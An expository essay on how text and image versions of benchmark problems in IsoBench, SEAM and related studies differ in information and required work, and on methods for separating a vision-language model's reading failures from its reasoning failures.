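In one problem, a student may close one of four switches in a circuit and wants the largest possible current through location Q. The description lists the resistors in each switch's branch: 1 and 3 ohms in series for W, 5 ohms for X, 2 and 4 ohms in series for Y, and 7 ohms for Z. It doesn't include the location of Q. If Q is on a wire that all four branches share, W is the best choice because its branch has the lowest total resistance, 4 ohms. If Q is inside the Z branch, closing W would send no current through it. Most readers would assume that Q is on the shared wire and get the expected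 answer, but they would be guessing at a fact that the description should include.

Another example asks which of two pairs of magnets exerts the greater force. The description gives the distances, 1.5 inches and 3 inches, but omits the sizes of the magnets, as does Claude 3's description of a similar figure. If the magnets in this figure are all alike, the omission doesn't affect the answer, but someone reading only the text still has to assume that they are.

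Other descriptions contain too much. A question about the number of chlorine atoms in a molecule comes with the formula C₈H₇Cl, which already gives the count of each element. A similar question about nitrogen comes with the SMILES string `CC1(C#N)CCCC(C)(C)[N](C1)=O`, which is also sufficient to answer the question, but the model has to find and count the two nitrogens itself.

Such hints are common in the chemistry items that Fu and colleagues released on Hugging Face. Nineteen of the 75 questions ask which of two solutions has the higher concentration of particles. In 13 of these, the description gives the number of particles in each solution. In the other six, it states which solution has more, for example that Solution B has more blue particles. Because the volumes are equal, that statement almost gives away the answer.

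Those six items could account for at most 8 points of the gap between text and image scores in chemistry, and only if a model got all six right from text and all six wrong from images. GPT-4 Turbo scored 94.7% with text and 69.3% with images, so most of its 25-point gap would remain even then. Descriptions with subtler hints, such as the chlorine formula, may explain some of the rest.

A few descriptions are wrong. One describes particles as purple when the question refers to them as pink, and another gives potassium the symbol for nickel. These errors do not change the correct answers, since the reader can still compare the two solutions or see that a compound contains two elements. A mismatch between versions affects sufficiency only if it changes the answer or makes it impossible to determine.

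### Chess positions and chess games

Chess notations are precise enough to show exactly which facts each version includes. A FEN string, the standard one-line code for a position, has six parts. This one comes from Hugging Face's *chess puzzles*, a collection of puzzle data:

`r6k/pp2r2p/4Rp1Q/3p4/8/1N1P2R1/PqP2bPP/7K b - - 0 24`

The long first part lists the pieces on each square, row by row. The `b` means that Black moves next. The first dash means that neither player may castle, and the second means that no *en passant* capture, a special capture of a pawn that has just advanced two squares, is available. Of the last two numbers, the first counts the moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the second counts the moves in the game.

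An ordinary picture of a chessboard shows where the pieces are but not whose turn it is. SEAM's turned boards show both. Sometimes the picture also shows that a player can no longer castle, because the king has left its starting square. But when the king and rooks are on their starting squares, the picture cannot show whether they have moved and returned.

On a sample puzzle from IsoBench, a model filled such a gap with a false statement. The puzzle's FEN contains `KQkq`, which means that both players may still castle on either side. A picture of the board does not show whether a king has moved earlier, but GPT-4V, given only the picture, wrote that the black king could not castle because it had already moved.

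The picture prompt in this example also omits whose turn it is, but a solver can deduce that it is White's. A black bishop is checking the white king, and a player may not end a turn with their own king in check. White cannot castle out of check, so the missing castling rights do not affect White's choice of move. The picture is therefore enough to find White's legal moves, although it contains less information than the FEN.

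PGN contains more information than FEN because it records the whole game. Playing through the moves produces the final position, but different games can lead to the same position. For example, the openings 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bc4 and 1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Nf3 lead to the same FEN. Converting a FEN to PGN and back therefore recovers the FEN, as long as any game that reaches the position is acceptable, but converting a PGN to FEN and back may not recover the original game.

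A PGN file may also state who won. The *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (rec.games.chess, 1994) uses `#` after a move to mark checkmate and a marker such as `1-0` at the end to record a win for White. *Chess_db* (2026) explains that the result can also appear in the header. Its sample file is the last game of Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against the computer Deep Blue. Kasparov resigned, so the final board shows no checkmate, and a solver who saw only the board could not be certain that White had won.

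This matters for IsoBench's winner task, in which a model decides whether a finished game was a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. With three possible answers, guessing would score 33.3%. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Format | What it contains | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board image | Pieces and squares | 54.3 | 45.7 | 41.5 |
| Piece list | Pieces and squares | 50.4 | 27.5 | 60.1 |
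| FEN | Position, turn, castling and en passant rights, move counts | 50.4 | 8.1 | 74.4 |
| PGN | Every move, and possibly the result | 85.7 | 69.8 | 66.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's 85.7% with PGN may not be evidence of a large format effect, because the formats did not offer the same information. If the PGN files kept their result markers, the model could have copied the answer. Fu and colleagues do not mention removing the markers. Their released data has a separate PGN field for each of the 257 games, so searching those fields for `#`, `1-0` and `0-1` would show how many items contain the answer. Deleting the markers and running the models again would show how much the markers had helped.

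The scores are ambiguous. Mixtral, an older open model, scored 70.5% with PGN and 7.4% with FEN, which suggests that naming the winner from PGN did not require much understanding of the position. But a model that copied a result from every file should have scored close to 100%, and Claude 3 did worse with PGN than with FEN. Fu and colleagues' general explanation for differences between text formats is that models do better with formats that were common in their training data, which could apply to PGN even if the files contain no result.

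It is also unclear how the games ended. The IsoBench appendix calls the task winner identification "from checkmate". If every decisive game ended in checkmate, the board image is sufficient, because the checkmated player lost and any game without checkmate was a draw. But the main text describes the set only as games that lasted more than nine rounds. If some players resigned or ran out of time, the final board would not reliably show who won.

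PGN also affects IsoBench's overall result. The benchmark's chess summary combines the winner task with the puzzles. It compares GPT-4 Turbo's score of 27.6% with images to its best text score, 42.8% with PGN. With FEN, the model scored 27.4%, so it did no better with text than with images. Replacing PGN with FEN would reduce its average advantage with text across all four subjects from 18.7 points to about 14.9. Claude 3's advantage with text in chess does not depend on PGN, since it scored 38.2% with FEN and 21.0% with images.

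The fairest comparison in the winner task is between the board image and the piece list, which contain the same facts. The models did not consistently do better with text. GPT-4 Turbo scored 3.9 points higher with the image and Gemini 18.2 points higher, while Claude 3 scored 18.6 points higher with the list.

Scores can differ widely even when two inputs carry the same information, and adding a redundant picture can also change a score. *Visual Sketchpad* (2024) gave models a drawing of the board for IsoBench's chess winner task, which already gave the position as FEN text. LLaVA-NeXT-13B improved from 5.8% to 36.7%, only slightly above chance, while the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B stayed at about 49%.

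### How much an imperfect match matters

Tang and colleagues describe FEN and the board image as having "perfect semantic equivalence" when they introduce SEAM, but later call perfect equivalence "a theoretical ideal". They argue that the castling and en passant rights missing from the image affect performance "in only a very small minority of cases", but they don't give a count.

The claim is plausible for most of SEAM's chess tasks. Finding a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, does not depend on castling rights. In the evaluation task, the wrong options differ from the correct one by about 300 centipawns, the value of three pawns, and losing the right to castle would seldom change an evaluation that much. The task most at risk is picking the only legal move from four options. If one of them is castling, two moves may look legal in the picture.

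A short program could replace the estimate with a count. For each of the 800 chess items, it would keep the pieces and the player to move, and list every combination of castling and en passant rights that the board allows. There are at most 16 combinations of castling rights and usually few or no possible en passant captures. The program would work out the correct option for each combination, using a chess engine for the puzzles and evaluations. The image would not be task-sufficient for any item whose correct option changed between combinations.

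The count would also cap how much of an accuracy gap the mismatch could explain. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 80.6% on SEAM's chess tasks with FEN and 71.8% with images, a difference of about 70 items out of 800. If the program found ten insufficient images, missing information could explain at most ten of those 70. It can't explain GPT-5's gap, because that model scored higher with images (74.6%) than with FEN (71.0%), which contains more information.

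## When equal information still means unequal work

Even when two versions of a problem contain the same information, one may take more work to solve. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, give the example of multiplying 73 × 27, which is easier than LXXIII × XXVII even though the answer is the same. Someone who struggles with the Roman numerals may still understand multiplication. Similarly, a model may do better with one version of a problem only because that version requires less work.

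### Informational and computational equivalence

Larkin and Simon's *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Two representations are *informationally equivalent* if a solver could construct each from the other, which is essentially the isomorphism of the previous section. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, every inference that is quick and easy from one is quick and easy from the other.

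The distinction dates from 1978, when Simon illustrated it in *On the Forms of Mental Representation* with a rectangle twice as wide as it is high. One line cuts the rectangle into two squares, another joins two opposite corners, and the question is whether the lines cross inside the rectangle. A solver could prove that they do from the axioms of geometry, solve a pair of equations, or look at a drawing. All three methods start from the same information, but for most people the drawing takes the least work and the proof takes the most. *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024) traces the idea to a 1970s dispute over whether people have image-like mental representations.

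How much work a representation takes also depends on the solver. Larkin and Simon point out that someone who reads Russian fluently in Cyrillic will have great difficulty with the same Russian in Roman letters, even if they read English every day. Similarly, a chess expert sees at once that a column of the board is open, while a beginner sees only separate empty squares. A claim that a plot and a formula are computationally equivalent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the solver.

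### A pulley problem solved twice

Larkin and Simon worked through a mechanics problem in both forms. A rope runs over pulley A, with one weight on its left end and a second, heavier weight on its right. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley C helps hold up the second weight. The system is in balance, the ropes and pulleys weigh nothing, and there is no friction. The task is to find how many times heavier the second weight is than the first.

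If the first weight is 1, the solution runs as follows:

- The first rope has a tension of 1 on both sides of pulley A.
- The second rope holds up pulley A against both sides of the first rope, so its tension is 1 + 1 = 2.
- The second rope pulls up on both sides of pulley C, which therefore lifts with a force of 2 + 2 = 4.
- The second weight hangs from pulley C and the first rope, so it weighs 4 + 1 = 5.

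Larkin and Simon broke this solution into seven inferences and compared how much searching each form required. In the sentence version, the problem is a list of 25 statements, such as "this weight hangs from that rope". The solver looks through the list for the facts it needs, starting from wherever it last found something useful. The first inference requires checking all 25 statements, because the solver must confirm that the first weight hangs from no other rope. All seven inferences take 138 checks in total.

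The diagram version groups the same facts by location. The solver sees everything at a location at once, and the next fact it needs is always at a neighbouring one, so it makes the same seven inferences with almost no searching. It may try a wrong rule at three points, but each attempt fails immediately.

The physics is the same in both versions, so the saving comes from how the facts are organised. Its size depends on Larkin and Simon's assumptions about search. For example, an index showing where each rope appears in the list would reduce the 138 checks. Larkin and Simon also assume a diagram already divided into labelled locations, whereas a vision-language model must first find the ropes and pulleys in the pixels.

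### One puzzle with several sets of rules

Psychologists have measured how much such differences affect people. Many of their experiments use the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three disks of different sizes on three pegs. The solver moves one disk at a time to reach a target arrangement and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Each disk can be on any of three pegs, so there are 3³ = 27 possible arrangements.

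Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, review a series of studies, including one by Simon and Hayes from 1976, that turned this puzzle into stories about monsters holding globes. In Monster Move, the monsters pass globes to one another. In Monster Change, each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size. The stories reverse the size order, so the larger globe moves first, but otherwise they correspond to the original exactly:

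| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Globe | Monster |
| Peg | Monster | Globe size |
| Move a disk to another peg | Pass a globe to another monster | Change the size of a monster's globe |

These puzzles are isomorphic, meaning that every arrangement and legal move in one has a counterpart in the others. Yet people took about twice as long, on average, to solve Monster Change as Monster Move. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested a wider range of versions in 1985. The hardest took 29.39 minutes and the easiest, the original puzzle with disks and pegs, took 1.83 minutes, a ratio of 16 to 1.

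Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute the difference to working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. To check a move in Monster Change, a person has to imagine a globe at its new size and then compare it with another globe. Monster Move requires only the comparison. Experimenters briefly showed people single moves and asked whether each was legal. People tended to take longer to answer when they had to picture more objects.

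This extra effort per move was too small to account for the whole difference in solution time. It mattered because it stopped people from planning even two moves ahead. They spent most of their time on slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal. Once they had mastered the rules, they finished in about a minute, whichever version they had. People with the harder puzzles could evidently reason about them, but took longer to reach the point where they could plan.

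Some changes to a puzzle don't make it harder. When Greeno and other researchers replaced the missionaries and cannibals in a river-crossing puzzle with other pairs, such as elves and men, solution times did not measurably change. Tools can also reduce the difference in difficulty between versions of a puzzle. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports that people solved Monster Change in half the time when they could manipulate the objects directly instead of using pencil and paper.

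Zhang and Norman tested whether a puzzle becomes easier when the objects themselves enforce some of the rules. They gave 18 students three versions of the Tower of Hanoi, all with the same three rules:

- **Oranges on plates.** The students had to memorise all three rules.
- **Rings on poles.** Stacking enforced one rule, since nobody can take a ring from under another.
- **Cups of coffee.** The cups enforced two rules, since a cup underneath another cannot be moved and a small cup placed on a larger one would spill the coffee.

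The more rules the objects enforced, the easier the puzzle was. Students took significantly less time and made significantly fewer moves and errors with the coffee cups than with the oranges, although most differences between neighbouring versions were not significant. Students broke only the rules they had to remember. The cups also made it easier to see a good strategy, which is to move the smallest object to its final place first. Students did this in 16 of 18 games with the cups, compared with 11 with the oranges and 10 with the rings.

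People also show format effects, so a format effect in a model is not enough to show that the model cannot reason. But the comparison with people is limited, because these experiments mainly measured time, while benchmarks usually measure accuracy. Extra work can lower accuracy if each step carries a risk of error. For example, a solver that gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will complete seven steps correctly 87% of the time, but 30 steps only 55% of the time. The causes may also differ, since a language model can refer back to its whole prompt and so need not have the memory limits that slowed people down.

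### Shortcuts in IsoBench

Fu and colleagues designed IsoBench's function tasks to be visually trivial for people but to require some mathematical maturity from anyone working with the formula. This suggests that the text version should be harder. In the breakpoint task, it is much easier. Consider a function with three pieces:

- 2x + 1 for x below −1
- −x − 2 for x from −1 to 2
- 3x − 10 for x above 2.

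The slope changes wherever one piece meets the next, so the number of breakpoints is the number of pieces minus one, which is two here. A model can get this answer by counting lines, without looking at the slopes. With the plot, it has to find each bend in the curve.

The text version of the breakpoints task seems to need little mathematics. In LaTeX, GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM-2 and Mixtral all scored 100% on breakpoints but only between 35% and 37% on the even-or-odd task, barely better than guessing.

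This one task accounts for much of IsoBench's mathematics gap. The first column below is the difference between the published LaTeX and image scores. The second is the same difference recalculated over the 640 even-or-odd and convexity problems alone:

| Model | Gap over all mathematics tasks (points) | Gap without breakpoints (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 29.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 37.5 | 13.0 |
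| Claude 3 Opus | 44.1 | 35.0 |

The shortcut is only part of the reason, because the models also scored well below chance on the breakpoint images, which an easy text version can't explain. Still, leaving out this task shrinks the gap by about two-thirds for GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini.

The convexity task has a subtler shortcut. The program builds each formula from terms that all curve the same way, so checking one term gives the right answer, although a solver who doesn't know this should check them all. GPT-4 Turbo still did better with the plots (74.8%) than with LaTeX (65.6%), so a shortcut in the text does not guarantee a higher text score.

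In the even-or-odd task, the formula requires some algebra, or just a search for odd powers, while the plot requires comparing the two halves of the curve. Neither version gives the answer as directly as a list of pieces does, but there is no obvious way to determine how many exponents take as much work to check as the two halves take to compare.

The chemistry questions show that the difference in work can also depend on the item. A solver can read the chlorine count from a formula but has to find every Cl label in a drawing. This adds little work for C₈H₇Cl, which has one chlorine, but more for hexachlorobenzene, C₆Cl₆, which has six. Fu and colleagues report that counting errors greatly reduced image scores in both the breakpoint and chemistry tasks.

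SEAM's carbon-counting task is closer to an equal match, because its text notation has a separate letter for each carbon atom and the solver must count in both versions. But structural diagrams usually leave most carbons unlabelled, so in the image version the solver must count corners and line ends instead of letters.

### Keeping the steps and changing the subject

*IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) also uses the word "isomorphic", but for pairs of problems with different content. The text-only benchmark contains 144 pairs of science problems. The two problems in each pair come from different sciences and must have the same solution steps but require entirely different domain knowledge.

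IsoSci pairs problems that are meant to require the same solution steps but different facts. One pair consists of a physics problem about the pressure of a gas and a chemistry problem about the acidity of a solution. In both, the solver recalls a formula, substitutes the given values and calculates the answer. IsoBench instead presents the same facts in different formats, which may change the solution steps.

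Abdaljalil and colleagues used the problem pairs to study *reasoning modes*, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. They made five comparisons, each between a reasoning configuration and a standard one. In two of them, the same model ran with its reasoning mode on and off. A gain is a problem that the reasoning configuration solved and the standard one did not. The researchers argue that gains caused by better reasoning should appear on both problems in a pair, because the steps are the same.

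Abdaljalil and colleagues found gains in 69 cases, counting each problem pair separately for each model comparison. In 63 of them (91.3%, 95% confidence interval 82.3% to 96.0%), only one of the two problems improved. They class these gains as dependent on knowledge and conclude that reasoning modes mainly help models retrieve facts on short problems of this kind.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, partly because the steps match only in outline. The gas problem needs multiplication and division, while the acid problem needs a square root and a logarithm. If the standard model could already solve the gas problem, better calculation would produce a gain only on the acid problem, and the method would attribute that gain to knowledge. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that improvements on only the harder problem can be counted this way and describe their percentage as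 an upper bound. Three language models rated whether the problems in each pair were equally difficult, but those ratings don't measure the work involved.

Second, many of the gains may be chance variation. In the two comparisons that switched reasoning on and off in the same model, reasoning corrected 29 answers and made 29 others wrong. Random gains would rarely fall on both problems in a pair, so chance alone would produce a high share of one-sided gains.

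### Ways to make the work more equal

One remedy is to have people solve every version. If they also take longer with the plot than with the formula, the model's lower score on plots may partly reflect the extra work. The study should record time as well as accuracy, because people may get nearly everything right in both formats. IsoBench's main results include scores for models and random guessing but not for people, so they don't test the claim that its function tasks are visually trivial.

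Versions of a problem that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model, because their skills differ. People vary in how well they know a notation, and a model may know SymPy better than most people but see plots less clearly. The tools must also match, because they affected how long people took to solve Monster Change.

Another option is to write a reference solver, a program that solves each version, and count its steps, as Larkin and Simon did. This would expose the breakpoint shortcut, because the text solver would only need to count lines. But the total depends on which operations count as single steps. Finding a bend might take one step for a program with a built-in bend detector and thousands for one that examines pixels. Even when two versions take the same number of steps, the steps may differ in difficulty, and the model may use a different method from the program's.

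Counting the words a model writes before answering would not solve this difficulty, because a short response may mean either that the problem took little work or that the model did less work than the problem required. Fu and colleagues found that models wrote less in response to images and sometimes answered directly, even when told to reason step by step.

The third remedy is to choose tasks with the same solution procedure in both formats. The breakpoint task could replace the list of pieces with a table of points. For the function above, the values at x = −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are

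−5, −3, −1, −2, −3, −4, −1, 2

The differences between neighbouring values are 2, 2, −1, −1, −1, 3 and 3. They change twice, so there are two breakpoints. The solver now has to look for changes in slope in both versions.

This removes the shortcut but does not make the slopes equally easy to recognise. Larkin and Simon note that people readily see smooth curves, peaks and breaks in a graph but not in a table of coordinates. A model might find subtraction easier than judging the angle of a line. Rendered text comes closest to keeping the procedure the same, because the words are identical once the model has read them, but reading them from pixels is still extra work. Restricting a benchmark to such tasks would also exclude many problems that people draw as diagrams because that makes them easier to solve.

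## Separating failures of reading from failures of reasoning

A model that answers an image question wrongly may have failed at reading or at reasoning. *Reading* means recovering the content of the problem from the input, such as the digits in a picture, the nodes that an edge joins or the square that a chess piece occupies. *Reasoning* means working from that content to an answer. When a text problem is rendered as an image, both versions require the same reasoning, but a wrong answer still doesn't show which stage failed.

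Researchers have four main ways to tell whether a model failed at reading a problem or at reasoning about it. They can ask the model to transcribe the problem before solving it, supply a correct reading, change the appearance of the input while keeping its content, or examine the model's internal activity.

### Transcribing before solving

In the strictest form of the transcription test, the model sees the image once and writes down its content, then answers from its own transcription without the image. Let T be the score with the original text, I the score with the image, and O the score with the model's own transcription. Then

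T − I = (T − O) + (O − I)

The first bracket is the loss from faulty transcription. The second is the loss from answering straight from the image when the model could have transcribed it. This interpretation assumes that writing a transcription has no other effect on the answer.

Fu and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2024 and called it *IsoScratchPad*. They also tried *IsoCombination*, which puts all the representations of a problem into one prompt. On IsoBench's maximum-flow problems, the percentages of correct answers were:

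| Model | Image | Own description (IsoScratchPad) | Best text version | All versions together (IsoCombination) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 36.7 | 52.3 | 56.3 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 12.5 | 22.7 | 73.4 | 75.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo recovered about 16 of the 20 points it had lost by describing the drawing first. Claude 3 remained 51 points below its text score, which suggests that its main difficulty was reading the graph from the drawing. Fu and colleagues found from the descriptions that models had trouble counting items and comparing numbers visually.

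A model may also start solving the problem while describing it, in which case O would measure some reasoning as well as reading. On the physics questions, Gemini 1.0 Pro scored higher with its own descriptions (76.0%) than with the hand-written ones (69.3%).

IsoCombination shows whether a model benefits from having several versions of a problem at once, but it can't locate a failure. With all the versions together, GPT-4 Turbo beat its best text score on maximum flow by nine points. On the connectivity problems, however, it fell from 95.1% with the story alone to 83.6% with all the versions.

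Van Sprang and colleagues used REST to test a simpler variant, giving the model a single prompt to transcribe the image and then solve the problem. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 10.1 points on the SOEBENCH equations but lost 3.5 on MMLU, and DeepSeek-VL2-Small lost about 13 on both MMLU and ARC. These figures cover only questions that the model could transcribe perfectly, so better or worse reading probably doesn't explain the changes. Transcribing evidently affects the answer in other ways, contrary to the assumption behind the split.

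### Short answers to images

Sun and colleagues used both forms of the transcription test in a larger experiment on rendered text. They compared seven models on seven datasets. Five of the datasets were ordinary text benchmarks that they rendered as images: MMLU, ARC, GPQA (graduate-level science), GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems) and HumanEval (programming). The other two, QASPER and SQuAD, ask about scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, for which page images already exist. The models received the questions in five ways:

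- as text
- as an image containing both the problem and the instruction
- as an image of the problem, with the instruction as text
- as an image, with a request to transcribe and solve in one response
- as an image to transcribe, followed by a new text prompt containing the transcription.

The differences were largest on GSM8K. The last column below shows results from an additional test in which the image also contained the sentence "Please think step-by-step."

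| Model | Text | Image | Image, instruction as text | Transcribe and solve in one response | Transcribe, then solve from text | Image with step-by-step request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 68.2 | not tested |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 66.4 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 56.9 | 94.8 | 87.0 |
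| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 73.9 | 87.9 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 40.4 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 75.9 | 55.1 | 73.2 |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points when the problems were shown as images instead of text, and recovered all of them when it transcribed the images first, so it could both read the problems and solve them. The drop came with much shorter responses, which averaged 32 characters with images and 617 with text.

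In one problem, a hiker on a 12-mile trail has covered six miles in two hours and wants to average four miles per hour overall. At that average the whole trail takes three hours, so she must walk the remaining six miles in one hour. Qwen3-VL-8B worked through these steps and answered 6 when given the problem as text, but wrote only "12" inside the required answer tags when given it as an image.

Sun and colleagues then tried to correct this behavior with further training. They took the model's own correct solutions to GSM8K training questions posed as text, and trained it to produce the same solutions when given the questions as images. Its score on test images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, while its text score stayed at about 94%. The vision encoder did not change during this training, so its output must already have contained the information the model needed to solve most of the problems.

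Training on all the solutions, including the wrong ones, worked almost as well, which suggests that the model mainly learned to write out its working. Training only the vision encoder also raised the image score, to 85.3%, so the experiment does not show that the fault lies only in the language model.

Training can shrink the gap between text and image scores mostly by lowering the text score. When the researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU instead, its MMLU gap shrank from 7.4 points to 0.5 because its text score fell by 6.2 points while its image score rose by only 0.7.

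### Output length as a confound

A confound is something that varies along with the factor under study and could produce the result by itself. On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote out different amounts of working for different input formats, and working matters a great deal in multi-step arithmetic. The 63-point gap is still a format effect, because the image led to the short answers. But the gap isn't evidence that the model misreads images or reasons badly about what it reads.

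GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on GSM8K with images than with text, so image input does not have to lower accuracy. Results can also depend heavily on the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% when the image contained the instruction and 4.5% when the instruction came as text. The model could read the problems, as its 94.9% score shows, so poor reading can't explain the drop.

The confound can affect text scores too. Pixtral-12B scored 3.8% with text but 73.2% when the image included a request for steps, so someone who saw only the text score might wrongly conclude that it couldn't do school arithmetic.

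The prompts may have encouraged short answers, because they told models to put only the final answer inside a pair of tags, which a model could take as a request to write nothing else. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote out its working when this instruction came as text but seldom when it was in the image. Sun and colleagues also ran the model on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, without any added instruction. There it wrote about 1,580 words per answer even when the whole question was in the image. Images alone therefore did not produce its short answers, which also depended on the prompt or the task.

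Length also can't explain every loss. On GSM8K, InternVL3-8B wrote slightly more with images (142 words on average) than with text (131), yet its accuracy was 35 points lower with images. On MMLU, it often transcribed the image before answering. After training on GSM8K solutions, its MMLU image answers shortened from 122 words to 78, while its accuracy doubled from 33.9% to 68.0%. A long response may contain transcription rather than reasoning, so evaluators need to check what the model wrote as well as how much.

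Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort 5,245 wrong answers into categories and had people check the categories. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of the errors with text input and 16.7% with image input, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. They conclude that image input leaves a model's knowledge and logic intact.

This conclusion is stronger than the figures support. If a model makes twice as many errors with images and the same share of them are reasoning errors, it makes twice as many reasoning errors. The rise in calculation errors was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared text and image errors within the same model and benchmark. They describe their evidence for the role of short answers as "correlational and intervention-based" rather than fully causal.

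A low score on the transcription test does not necessarily mean that a model misread the images. GPT-5.2 did no worse with images than with text, but its score fell to 68.2% when it solved the problems from its own transcriptions. Taken literally, the split would attribute a 28-point loss to faulty reading and a 28-point gain to answering from the image. More plausibly, the transcription step went wrong in some way. In a separate check, two other models were asked to transcribe images, and 15 of their 300 responses instead followed the instruction in the image to answer the problem. A high score after transcription is stronger evidence than a low one, because it shows that the model can both read and solve the problems.

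### Changing the appearance of an image

If changing the font or resolution reduces both transcription accuracy and the score, misreading is the likely cause of the lower score. If the score changes while transcription stays accurate, the cause is probably something else.

REST+ contains examples of both reading and reasoning failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly transcribed 94.3% of the images at the highest resolution but only 57.4% at the lowest, where its answers were also much less consistent. Most models scored higher with red or yellow text than with black, even on questions they had transcribed correctly.

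The evidence on fonts conflicts. Sun and colleagues compared their default font with a monospaced font, a handwriting font and inverted colours. The change in accuracy was statistically significant in 38 of 60 comparisons, but only handwriting lowered accuracy on average. Two models that transcribed samples of the handwriting got at most 6.1% of the words wrong, so illegibility is unlikely to fully explain the drop. However, a single misread digit can lead to a wrong answer in an arithmetic problem.

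Van Sprang and colleagues found no clear effect of font. Sun and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of measure, since Van Sprang and colleagues studied accuracy while REST measures consistency, the share of questions that get the same answer in every version. A new font could change which questions a model gets right without changing how many, which would lower consistency but leave accuracy the same.

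A large change in accuracy between two fonts always reduces consistency. Suppose a model scores 80% in one font and 42% in another. At least 38% of its answers must differ, because the same answer can't be right in one font and wrong in the other. Van Sprang and colleagues found that accuracy varied by no more than two points between fonts for most models.

Other differences between the experiments seem more likely explanations. REST+ used a cursive typeface rather than imitation handwriting, tested fonts only on MMLU, and always asked for step-by-step reasoning. The 38-point change in the other experiment was also the largest among many models and datasets.

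On QASPER, which uses real papers, GPT-5.2 scored 55.4% with the papers' plain text, 71.6% with that text rendered as images, and 75.2% with images of the original pages. Sun and colleagues suggest that models do well on the original pages because their training data contained many similar documents. But the familiar look of a paper can account for only about four of the 20 points between plain text and original pages, since the rendered text lacks that look. The other 16 or so must come from something that both kinds of image share and the text version lacks, which the experiment did not isolate.

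When formats use distinct notations, the appearance of an image seems to matter more for some subjects than others. Changing the appearance of SEAM's chess and chemistry images hardly affected accuracy, but redrawing a graph can move every node. *Visual Graph Arena* reports that people were nearly perfect at recognising and analysing redrawn graphs, while models failed completely at detecting whether two drawings showed the same graph.

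That failure could come from reasoning as well as reading. On IsoBench's version of this task, seven language models given adjacency matrices scored between 47.7% and 62.5%, where guessing would score 50%. Most of them could not do the task even without a drawing to interpret.

*Graph Visualizations in Prompts for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2026) gives more direct evidence that layout matters by comparing several drawings of the same graphs. It concludes that layout is "not merely a cosmetic property", because it can expose or obscure the structure the model needs. Models did better with both text and a drawing than with either alone, but the benefit shrank as graphs became more complex.

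### Misreading text

Reading errors also occur with text. Tang and colleagues traced some wrong answers on SEAM to tokenizers, which could merge separate symbols into a single token. In SMILES strings, this could happen to `cc`, which stands for two ring carbons, and to `([`, which joins the start of a branch to the start of a specially marked atom. In chess FEN strings, it could happen to `PP`, which means two white pawns on neighbouring squares.

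To test whether tokenization affects accuracy, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B the chess problems again with every symbol as a separate token. Its accuracy fell from 0.542 to 0.540, a difference of one or two questions out of 800.

This result does not show that tokenization is harmless. Tang and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. The new tokens matched the pieces better, but the model had been trained on FEN with the old ones and had seen two separate `P` tokens in a row less often. Training one copy of a model on each tokenization would remove that difference in familiarity. A simpler check would be to have the model list the piece on each square before solving the problem, which is the text equivalent of transcribing an image.

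Tang and colleagues also noticed that text had the smallest advantage over images in chess and chemistry, the two fields with the worst tokenization. The advantage was much larger for graphs, whose matrices split cleanly into digits and commas. This fits their explanation, but graph drawings are also especially hard for models to read, and that difficulty could produce the same pattern.

### Supplying the correct reading

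Researchers can give a model the correct transcription instead of relying on its own. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) did this with scatter plots in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*. Their test set, FUGU, contains 768 plots of one to 16 coloured shapes, with 3,968 questions about the number of points, their positions, the distances between them, the highest or lowest point, and the averages.

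The three models in the study answered between 55% and 69% of the questions correctly. All three were always right when counting one point and always wrong when counting 16. Two of them often wrote down the points' coordinates before calculating, and mistakes in those coordinates led to wrong answers. When the researchers supplied the correct coordinates, accuracy rose substantially on questions about one or a few points, which shows that the models could do the mathematics for these questions but had misread the plot.

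Giving models the correct coordinates generally worsened their performance on questions about patterns across many points, such as correlations and clusters. As Larkin and Simon's comparison of graphs and tables would predict, a trend visible in a plot takes more work to find in a list of coordinates. Supplying coordinates to remove reading errors can therefore also change how much reasoning a question requires.

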